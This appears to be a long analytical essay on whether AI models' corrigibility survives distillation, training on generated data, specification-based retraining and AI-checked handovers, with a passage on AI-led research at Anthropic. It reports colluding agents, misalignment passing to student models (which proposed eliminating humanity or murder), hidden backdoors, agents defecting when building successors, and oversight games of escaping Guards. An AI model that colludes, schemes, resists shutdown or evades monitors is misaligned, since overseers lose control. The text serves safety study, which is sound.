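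The effect wore off over three rounds when collusion was easy. Early successes encouraged the other agents and raised the collusion rate when t was 2 or 4, while early failures discouraged them when t was 6 or 8. The payoffs help explain this, because colluding is worthwhile on average only if it succeeds more than half the time. If each of the other seven agents colludes independently with the same probability, that probability must exceed about 9 per cent when t is 2, 36 per cent when t is 4, 64 per cent when t is 6 and 91 per cent when t is 8.

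With t at 4, GRPO had therefore brought the agents down almost exactly to the tipping point, where one lucky round could make collusion look worthwhile to all of them. Reducing the rate to 10 per cent would have left a wider margin, since an agent that tried to collude would then succeed only about 3 per cent of the time. A developer can also raise the tipping point by making it harder for a few agents to profit from breaking the rules together, and this safeguard doesn't depend on how well the training lasts.

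## Passing dispositions on through training data and written specifications

When a company replaces one language model with the next, the new model may have none of its predecessor's memories or tools, and sometimes none of its weights. It still tends to resemble the old model, partly because older models produce much of what it learns from. Developers use older models to write training text in bulk, and train unfinished models on finished models' answers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chain of models can also form without anyone planning it, because web pages contain more and more machine-written text. Older models may also write or rank the answers that teach a new model what people prefer. The developer then shapes the new model to fit a written specification.

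In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Usually the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The student can also learn to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. In a third method, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher only supplies the probability that it would have chosen each token.

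A student model can learn docility from training on answers that show it. A disposition can pass to a student model even when nobody can see it in the training data.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published the latest version of their paper in April 2026. The researchers told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removed the 23 to 38 per cent of answers that were in the wrong format. The researchers then trained a student, another copy of GPT-4.1 with no instruction about owls, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

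The student then named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Computer code and written-out reasoning also carried traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

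Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher model that gave harmful answers, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* quotes some replies from the student trained on these lists. The student proposed "eliminating humanity" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and it advised a user who was tired of their husband to kill him.

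The transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model. It is therefore more likely between two versions trained from the same starting weights than between two models built separately.

### Why imitation carries more than the text

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights. A little training on some goal moves the teacher's weights by εΔ, where ε is small and Δ is the direction that most quickly reduces the teacher's loss, its error on that goal. The student then takes one small step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all, such as lists of numbers. If J is the matrix that describes how those outputs respond to changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about εJΔ. The student's step s is therefore

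s = ηεJᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's direction is

Δ · s = ηε|JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's goal if the steps are small enough. It moves towards the goal whenever the teacher's training has changed the outputs that the student imitates.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its tendency to obey is a + b, while the numbers it writes depend only on a. Training one copy, the teacher, to obey raises both weights to 0.1 and its tendency to obey to 0.2. Training a second copy, the student, only on the teacher's numbers raises a to 0.1 and leaves b at 0. The student's tendency to obey rises to 0.1, although none of its training data concerned obedience. If the student were built differently, so that its tendency to obey was b − a, learning the same numbers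 would make it less obedient.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a cleaner test that uses small image networks. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and also has some extra, untrained outputs. The student starts from the same weights and, without seeing any digits or labels, learns only to reproduce those extra outputs on images of random noise.

In a replication, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that such students identified 55 per cent of digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26 to 76 per cent. Guessing would give about 10 per cent. The student's training steps were almost unrelated to the direction that would have improved its digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But the cosine was positive in 78 per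 cent of steps, so very small improvements could add up over many steps.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that docility will survive a whole training run because, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, it covers only the first step near the shared starting point. As the teacher moves further from that point, its signal becomes stronger at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change.

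*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for language models. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a network's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that telling a teacher model to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that training a student model on number sequences the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the sequences, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they reversed the shift inside a trained student, over half of the trait disappeared.

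This explanation also accounts for why traits fail to pass between different models, which represent the same concept with different vectors. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own vector for a trait to OLMo, an open model, it became worse at predicting number lists that Qwen, another open model, had written with the same trait. Transfer between different models may still sometimes be possible. Vo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed through ordinary language between models with different architectures.

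### The objection that the effect is an artefact

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a common training shortcut that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small adapter instead. The adapter's capacity depends on a number called its rank. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for owls at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

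The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9 per cent with an empty one.

Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank adapters, but they treat the adapters as part of the mechanism. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on an adapter. The effect appeared in the digit networks without one. Given the objection, accidental transfer is less likely when a developer trains all of a large model's weights, but many developers use adapters because they take less compute.

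Work published in October 2026 suggests that the effect is broader than it had seemed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through all eight of its new training tasks. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that an improved ability to count letters, a tendency to hack in an agent's working environment, and a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger) could be transferred. It also reports that the effect is still sensitive to the precise setup.

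### Good and bad dispositions take the same route

Few developers would train a product on lists of numbers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary requests instead. They trained copies of the open model Llama-3.1-8B to give bad advice or bad critiques in medicine or sport. These copies gave coherent but misaligned answers 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original. The researchers then used the copies as teachers for students that started from the original model.

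The students learned from harmless prompts, either a broad set of everyday requests or mathematics problems. When a teacher wrote answers to the everyday requests, another AI model removed any that looked misaligned. The table shows how often the students then gave misaligned answers.

| What the student learned from | Everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
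| The teacher's probabilities for tokens the student chose | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In the middle row, the student never trained on text the teacher had written. In a related test, Askin and colleagues also screened the student's own answers before the teacher scored them. This removed 15 to 20 per cent of them, but just as much misalignment passed to the student. A developer who uses an old model only to score a new one could therefore still pass on the old model's faults.

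Askin and colleagues found that a student model's misalignment depended more on its teacher than on the model that wrote the training text. They had a teacher misaligned in medical tutoring supervise a student based on Qwen3-14B. The student gave misaligned answers 51.7 per cent of the time when the text came from a model misaligned in sports summaries, and 52.8 per cent when it came from a model misaligned in medical tutoring. With a teacher misaligned in sports summaries, the rates on the two sets of text were only 12.8 and 16.4 per cent, so inspecting the training text is a poor substitute for inspecting the teacher.

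Aligned teachers were even more effective in the other direction, bringing misaligned students close to the original model's level even though the prompts were unrelated to safety. Askin and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training made these models easier to restore than to corrupt. This is encouraging for docility, since a docile predecessor may pass on more than its examples explicitly teach. But the study measured harmful answers, not whether the models accepted correction or shutdown.

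A student model may also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. In tests with preferences for 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student could acquire a similar trait more strongly than the teacher's own. If an old model is known to ignore interruptions, inspectors should therefore also test its successor for related faults, such as resisting edits to its instructions.

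*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports that its method, STIFLE, can detect and prevent subliminal transfer without harming performance on the training task. If the method works widely, it might also stop docility from passing unnoticed between models, and the developer would have to instil docility in some other way.

### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues tested how long a hidden trait lasts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 number lists. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a filter and had this copy write the next lists. They continued this process for ten generations in three separate lineages.

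When asked to choose an animal, the founders mentioned owls in every answer. Their immediate students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The loss slowed over time, with each generation keeping about 86 per cent of the previous one's rate between generations one and five, and about 93 per cent after that. If every later generation kept 93 per cent, the rate would fall below 1 per cent after about 42 more generations. Vo and colleagues could not tell whether it would fall to zero or level off.

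When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, but its internal activity still shifted in the founders' direction on every question. When they added the students' shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in about 19 per cent of answers, even without the system prompt. An inspector who tests a model under the wrong prompt could therefore miss an inherited fault. Inherited docility could also depend on the prompt, and might no longer show in a model's answers after a customer replaces the system prompt.

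A founder's test score also poorly predicted what it would pass on. Eight founders all scored 100 per cent for owls, but the share of their output that survived the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. One founder wrote mostly words, which left its students too few lists to learn from, and its lineage lost the trait. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three successful founders because much of their output passed the filter, so the decay rates describe favourable cases.

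*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied traits that remain visible in the training text, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. Each model learned from its predecessor's answers to personal dilemmas or from documents its predecessor wrote. When every generation restarted from the original model, most traits held steady or faded, and some lasted 20 rounds. In the experiments with documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one very superstitious model ended up writing little but emojis.

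The exception was a form of preference training in which each generation started from its predecessor's weights and learned to favour the predecessor's answers over the original model's. Under this training, traits grew reliably while the text stayed fairly coherent. Starting each generation from the original model instead removed nearly all of this growth. Roe and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. They are most concerned about traits that users reward, such as sycophancy.

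A restart limits the growth of bad traits but doesn't stop good ones from fading. A lineage that passes on docility by imitation will probably lose some of it unless each generation also learns it from another source.

### Model collapse

Repeatedly training models on text generated by their predecessors can degrade many traits, a problem researchers call model collapse. Each training set is a finite sample of what the previous model could write, so rare material tends to drop out. Suppose one text in 1,000 shows a machine accepting an unwelcome correction. A sample of 1,000 texts will contain no such example with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A successor trained only on a sample without one has nothing to imitate, and its own output is unlikely to restore the behaviour. Accepting shutdown comes up in few conversations, so it might be among the first behaviours to disappear.

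In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, the model ends up producing the same token every time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes collapse as a random walk of the model's parameters, a process closely related to drift. It adds that a consistent bias in how models learn from the data speeds up the collapse.

The main reply is that developers can keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirms that models tend towards collapse when each generation's output replaces the real data. But when the researchers kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, models of various sizes and designs avoided collapse. They also proved that, for a simple statistical model, adding data this way keeps the error below a fixed limit, however many generations follow.

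Error grows more slowly when data accumulate because the older data dilute each new batch. Suppose each generation's sampling adds one unit of variance to the error. If new data replace the old, the variance reaches 100 units after 100 generations. If data accumulate in equal batches, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the pool in generation n, so it adds only 1/n² units. The total variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65 units.

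Researchers still disagree about how well this protection works. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. If so, developers may need to add fresh real data in every generation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. Part of the disagreement seems to be about whether a bounded loss counts as collapse.

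The equivalent of real data for docility would be a permanent collection of human-written examples in which a machine accepts correction and shutdown. A developer could add this collection to every generation's training data, in a large enough proportion that generated text does not swamp it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A disposition can also disappear in a single round of training. Fine-tuning on a new task rewards success at that task, and unless the developer includes examples of refusal, nothing in the training preserves refusals. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe in this way when trained on tasks the models had generated themselves.

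Sometimes the damage extends well beyond the new task. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model only on insecure code, and it began to endorse rule by AI and extremist politics in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adding a steering vector for honesty raised the honesty score above its original level, but 20.8 to 24.2 per cent of answers were still misaligned.

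Askin and colleagues studied how far misalignment spreads beyond the bad answers a model is trained on. They built twelve narrow datasets of bad answers, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and trained a separate model on each. Misalignment spread more easily to new subjects than to new tasks. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine was more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write bad critiques. A test of docility should therefore vary the task a model is doing when someone interrupts it, as well as the subject.

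Training on good answers from almost any of the twelve combinations repaired the damage, bringing misalignment close to zero regardless of which combination had caused it. A developer who notices the problem can correct it without knowing which training data were responsible, but has to do so before the damaged model teaches a successor.

By 2026, researchers had found emergent misalignment in several families of models but had not agreed on its cause. Askin and colleagues cite studies that attribute it to a general "persona" inside the model, and one by Jeremiah Giordani that links it to the erosion of earlier safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Two models that behaved equally well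 before such training might therefore lose their docility in different situations.

### Installing the disposition again

Developers can recover from all these losses by training every generation to fit the same written specification. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the Model Spec sets out how the company's models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution.

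The predecessor often helps apply the written specification. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, which Anthropic can use to train future versions.

A simple model shows how errors build up when an older model helps in this way. Let xₜ be the gap between the docility of generation t and the level the specification calls for. If a successor inherits a fraction a of its predecessor's gap, then

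xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + eₜ

where eₜ is the new error from that generation's training. Suppose first that these errors are random, with a typical size of σ. When a is 1, as in pure copying, the typical gap grows without limit, like the error in the robots' receivers. When a is below 1, it settles at σ / √(1 − a²). If training instead errs by the same amount b in the same direction every time, the gap settles at b / (1 − a).

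| Fraction of the gap inherited | Typical gap from random errors | Gap from a constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | b |
| 0.5 | 1.15σ | 2b |
| 0.9 | 2.29σ | 10b |
| 1 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Random errors are therefore a minor problem, even if successors inherit half of each gap. A constant bias is more serious. If older models always rank answers that avoid interruption slightly too highly, and successors inherit nine tenths of the gap, the bias eventually grows tenfold even though the specification never changes.

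Subliminal learning could increase *a* without anyone noticing. Live Science quotes Cloud and colleagues' warning that data from a misaligned model "might transfer misalignment to later versions", even if developers remove the visible signs. Training the student from a new set of starting weights should weaken this effect, but the student would still learn what the older model's answers and rankings openly show.

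Each installation can also fail on its own. If each installation independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, the latest model has a 99 per cent chance of being docile, however long the lineage is. But the chance that all of the first 50 generations were docile is about 61 per cent. The failures might not be independent, because an ambiguous sentence could mislead the developer or the model in the same way every time.

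A written specification may not give every model in a lineage the same disposition. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to the company's mainline, general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so some branches of a lineage may get a different disposition. Developers also revise these documents. In one update, OpenAI (2026) clarified how models should handle false premises and removed outdated guidance for models that predate its reasoning systems. Such changes are deliberate, but a long series of them could still make later models very different from the lineage's founder.

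OpenAI has published one of the few comparisons of dispositions across released models. It tested how often each model complied with the Model Spec.

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Compliance generally rose, whereas it should have fallen if errors had built up quickly from one model to the next. The trend is less clear among models of the same type. The Instant models gained two points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, while the Thinking models lost two between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Six models are also too few to reveal slow drift. OpenAI wrote the specification, trained the models and designed the test. The test may favour newer models if OpenAI trained them on a more recent version of the specification.

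The score covers everything from safety to personality and tone, so a model could score higher overall while becoming less docile. OpenAI does report improvement in respecting the chain of command (the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users), which is closer to docility. A more direct test would give every released model the same corrections and shutdown orders mid-task, under several system prompts, and would stay the same when the specification is revised.

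## AI systems that build and check their successors

People may not be able to keep testing AI systems for docility indefinitely. They can't read everything that thousands of AI agents write in a week, and they may be unable to judge the work of a model more capable than they are. Many researchers therefore plan to have each generation check the next. Developers first build a model they can trust, which then helps train and test a slightly more capable one. If the new model passes, it checks the next one.

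A docile AI system that checks its successor could repair faults that copying or distillation would pass on. But if the checker has a fault, it could approve the same fault in its successor.

### From staged supervision to a handover

Nick Bostrom described an early version of this approach in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined upgrading a group of artificial minds in small steps, while those not yet upgraded watched those that had been. Each supervisor would be only slightly less able than the mind it watched, and a designer could assign several supervisors to each upgraded mind.

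In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines their answers. Developers then train the next model to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of that model help the person with harder questions. If the question is whether a software update would weaken an off switch, one copy might list the parts the update affects while others check each part. The person stays in charge of every round but relies on the copies for more of the detail each time, so a mistake the copies share can end up in the next model.

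Both plans depend on what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training a large model on a small model's labels, some of which were wrong. They measured how much of the gap the large model recovered between the small model's score and its own score when trained on correct labels. For example, if those scores are 60 and 80, and the large model scores 70 when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

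The large models usually did better than their supervisors. With a training method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, labels from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 could bring it close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The large model had already learned much of what it needed, so the flawed labels were enough to indicate which task to do.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the weak model must perform well on new examples and be well calibrated, so that when it is 80 per cent confident, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. Developers also have to avoid training the strong model for so long that it learns the weak model's mistakes. For one type of problem, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least the amount they disagree.

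That result is encouraging for capability but has no obvious equivalent for docility. A student that disagrees with its teacher about a sum may well be right. But if it disagrees about whether to accept a shutdown order, it has either corrected for a mistake in the labels or failed to learn the disposition. Developers can't tell which from the disagreement alone, and a method that encourages the student to trust its own confident answers could make that failure more likely.

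In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, considers when people should hand safety work over to AI altogether. He argues that researchers like him should aim to make themselves obsolete. They wouldn't have to solve the problem of controlling vastly more capable systems themselves if they could build AI agents they trusted to work on it.

Clymer suggests that these agents might be a varied group of imitations of a human safety researcher. They would probably go wrong in slightly different ways, so they might be able to find and fix one another's faults, using lie detection on a model's internal activity or ordinary tests of its behaviour. He says he doesn't know whether they could.

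The agents might also only pretend to be trustworthy. Clymer gives the example of an agent that intends to carry out six-month tasks safely, then defect when it is put in charge of creating its successor. He thinks testers might be able to detect this intention, and that this is at least easier than preparing agents for situations very unlike their training. Still, a long record of safe work would be poor evidence of how such an agent would behave, because none of that work involved building a successor.

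### Chains with and without correction

If each handover preserves docility with probability 0.99 and nothing ever restores it, a lineage has a 90 per cent chance of still being docile after ten handovers and a 61 per cent chance after fifty. A checker that can correct its successor changes this considerably. As before, let e be the chance of losing docility at each step and c the chance of regaining it. If xₙ is the probability that generation n is docile, then

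xₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)xₙ + c(1 − xₙ)

With e at 0.05 and c at 0.5, a lineage with a docile founder has a 95 per cent chance of being docile after one handover, 92.8 per cent after two and 91.7 per cent after three. The chance then settles at 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91 per cent. This lineage fails five times as often at each step as the uncorrected one, but from the tenth generation onwards it is more likely to be docile.

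The 91 per cent figure is an average over generations. The chance that all fifty generations are docile is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, and it doesn't depend on c because correction comes only after a failure. On average, a lineage will have between two and three lapses over the fifty generations, each lasting two generations. This may be tolerable if developers keep the faulty models in a sandbox until they have fixed them, but not if one non-docile generation could do irreversible harm.

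Correction also has to keep working. The table shows the long-run share of docile generations when e stays at 0.05 and c varies.

| Chance of correction per generation | Long-run share of docile generations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 17% |

As successors become more capable than their checkers, c could fall from one row to the next within a single lineage. If it starts at 0.5 and loses a fifth of its value at every handover, about 75 per cent of lineages will be docile after ten generations and 51 per cent after twenty, and the share will keep falling.

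### Whether corrigibility is a basin of attraction

In his essay "Corrigibility", quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Christiano argues that a lineage of AI agents could correct itself because the agents would want to. An agent will generally prefer to build agents that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion will probably persist, or grow as later agents make mistakes of their own. But a corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the *overseer's* preferences, even if its own idea of them is not quite right. Its successors should therefore be closer to what the overseer wants, much as a ball released near the bottom of a bowl rolls towards the centre. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction.

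In the simple model of inherited gaps, he claims that each successor inherits only a fraction of its predecessor's gap. The size of the basin matters as much as the pull towards its centre. Suppose a successor inherits half the gap, and each handover adds a random error drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the basin's edge is at 3σ, meaning that an agent whose docility falls short by more than this no longer wants correction, roughly one lineage in five will cross it within fifty generations. If the edge is at 5σ, fewer than one in 2,000 will. Much of the argument therefore depends on the basin being broad, but nobody has measured where the edge is for a real system.

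Jeremy Gillen objected to the whole picture in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025). He describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. Corrigibility matters because an agent without it generally has an incentive to interfere with that process. On this account, a corrigible agent lets the engineers push it towards the centre of the basin but may do little to move there itself. The value of c then depends on how well the engineers find and understand faults, and it will drop when they meet one they don't understand.

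This objection seems right about agents that merely tolerate correction. The agents that Soares and colleagues studied accept their own shutdown but won't give up even a little normal utility to keep their successors obedient, so they would not restore docility in a lineage that was losing it. Christiano's argument needs an agent that cares what kind of successors its overseer would want. Such an agent might report a fault that the engineers had missed, which is more than Gillen's description allows for. But developers would have to instil that concern first, and like any other part of docility, it could be lost when one generation builds the next.

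The overseer's preferences can also change. If an AI system explains things so persuasively that its overseer comes to hold a mistaken view, a system that follows the overseer's current preferences has no reason to undo the change. One reply is that most overseers, if asked beforehand, would refuse to let an AI system change their values without their knowledge, and a corrigible system would respect that. This reply covers manipulation that the system recognises, but not unintended persuasion by a system that is only trying to be clear.

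### Nested oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on a weaker system's chance of overseeing a stronger one. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to get around it. Each model has two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

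p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, and a Guard 400 points ahead wins ten in eleven. To win 99 games in 100, as in the chain with 0.99 at every handover, it must be about 800 points ahead.

A checker can have this advantage even if it is less capable overall, provided the game favours Guards. Engels and colleagues measured overall capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They found that a model's skill as a Guard or a Houdini often rises roughly linearly with its overall rating, though a game may have a floor below which models can't play at all and a ceiling above which extra ability doesn't help.

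In nested oversight, the first Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which becomes the Guard for the next, and so on. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In one example, the target is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis, and both roles improve at the same rate as overall ability.

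| Number of steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 320 | 86% | 23% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard, but Guards must win more of them. Four steps are best here. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if Guards have no advantage over equally capable Houdinis, because every extra game is another in which the Guard is weaker. Their results for four actual games use the best number of steps for each and a target 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

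| Game | The Guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The higher rate in Debate, 51.7 per cent, is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. The rates fall further as the target gets stronger. More capable models were better Guards in Debate and Wargames, but their skill as Houdinis hardly changed. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards, mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked. The working backdoors of the more capable models were no harder to spot.

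The researchers told every Houdini to resist, so a checker's success rate of 10 per cent does not mean that docility would be lost in nine handovers out of ten. Suppose that only 5 per cent of successors would resist, that a checker catches a tenth of these, and that developers replace each one it catches with a docile model. Then 4.5 per cent of handovers fail, and the chance that ten in a row succeed is 63 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without a checker and 78 per cent with one that catches half of the resisters. A checker as weak as those in three of the four games would add very little, and most of the lineage's docility would have to come from training.

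These rates also warrant caution because Engels and colleagues used simple games and models available in early 2025. They simulated a single step of oversight and used it to calculate results for chains of several steps, but they note that errors at different steps could be linked in practice. The models also role-played an escape, which is quite different from actually escaping.

Their model has no correction at all. If every failure is permanent, happens with probability p at each handover, and handovers are a time τ apart, the chance of still being in control falls by half after

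t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

Engels and colleagues call this the control half-life. With p at 0.01, it is 69 handovers, or about 34 years if a new generation arrives every six months and about 11 years if one arrives every two months. Faster AI development therefore shortens the half-life in years, even if the checking at each handover is as good as before.

### How much of the work AI already does

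In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company rated its work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of the work under close direction. None of it had reached AL5, so no Claude model was yet building its successor alone.

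Checking this work is more automated than the work itself. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion that Anthropic analysed that month. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second system reviews actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

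A block rate this low could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor misses most violations. Anthropic could distinguish the two by having people plant known violations and counting how many the monitor catches. Even a good result would describe only the agents' present conduct. To learn whether docility passes to the next model, someone would have to compare models trained with more help from Claude to models trained with less.

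Anthropic has also applied AI to safety research, and in August 2026 it reported on what it calls automated alignment researchers. According to Raj, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part that AI was driving. The automated researchers would be the natural candidates to check a successor, but an agent that makes fast progress on a safety problem with a clear score can still be a poor judge of whether a new model would accept shutdown, for which no such score exists.

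The most detailed outside evidence on Anthropic's pace came on 5 November from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, after an eleven-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration but considered that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. People still controlled the process, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

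Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster.

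Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company wrote in its filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

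All these figures measure capability and speed, which matter for docility mainly because they affect how much time is left for testing. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each faster generation leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next. If testers have half as long and can't run more trials at once, they complete half as many trials, and the lowest failure rate that a clean record can rule out doubles. Automated testers could make up the difference, but the tests would then be only as reliable as the model running them.

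### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

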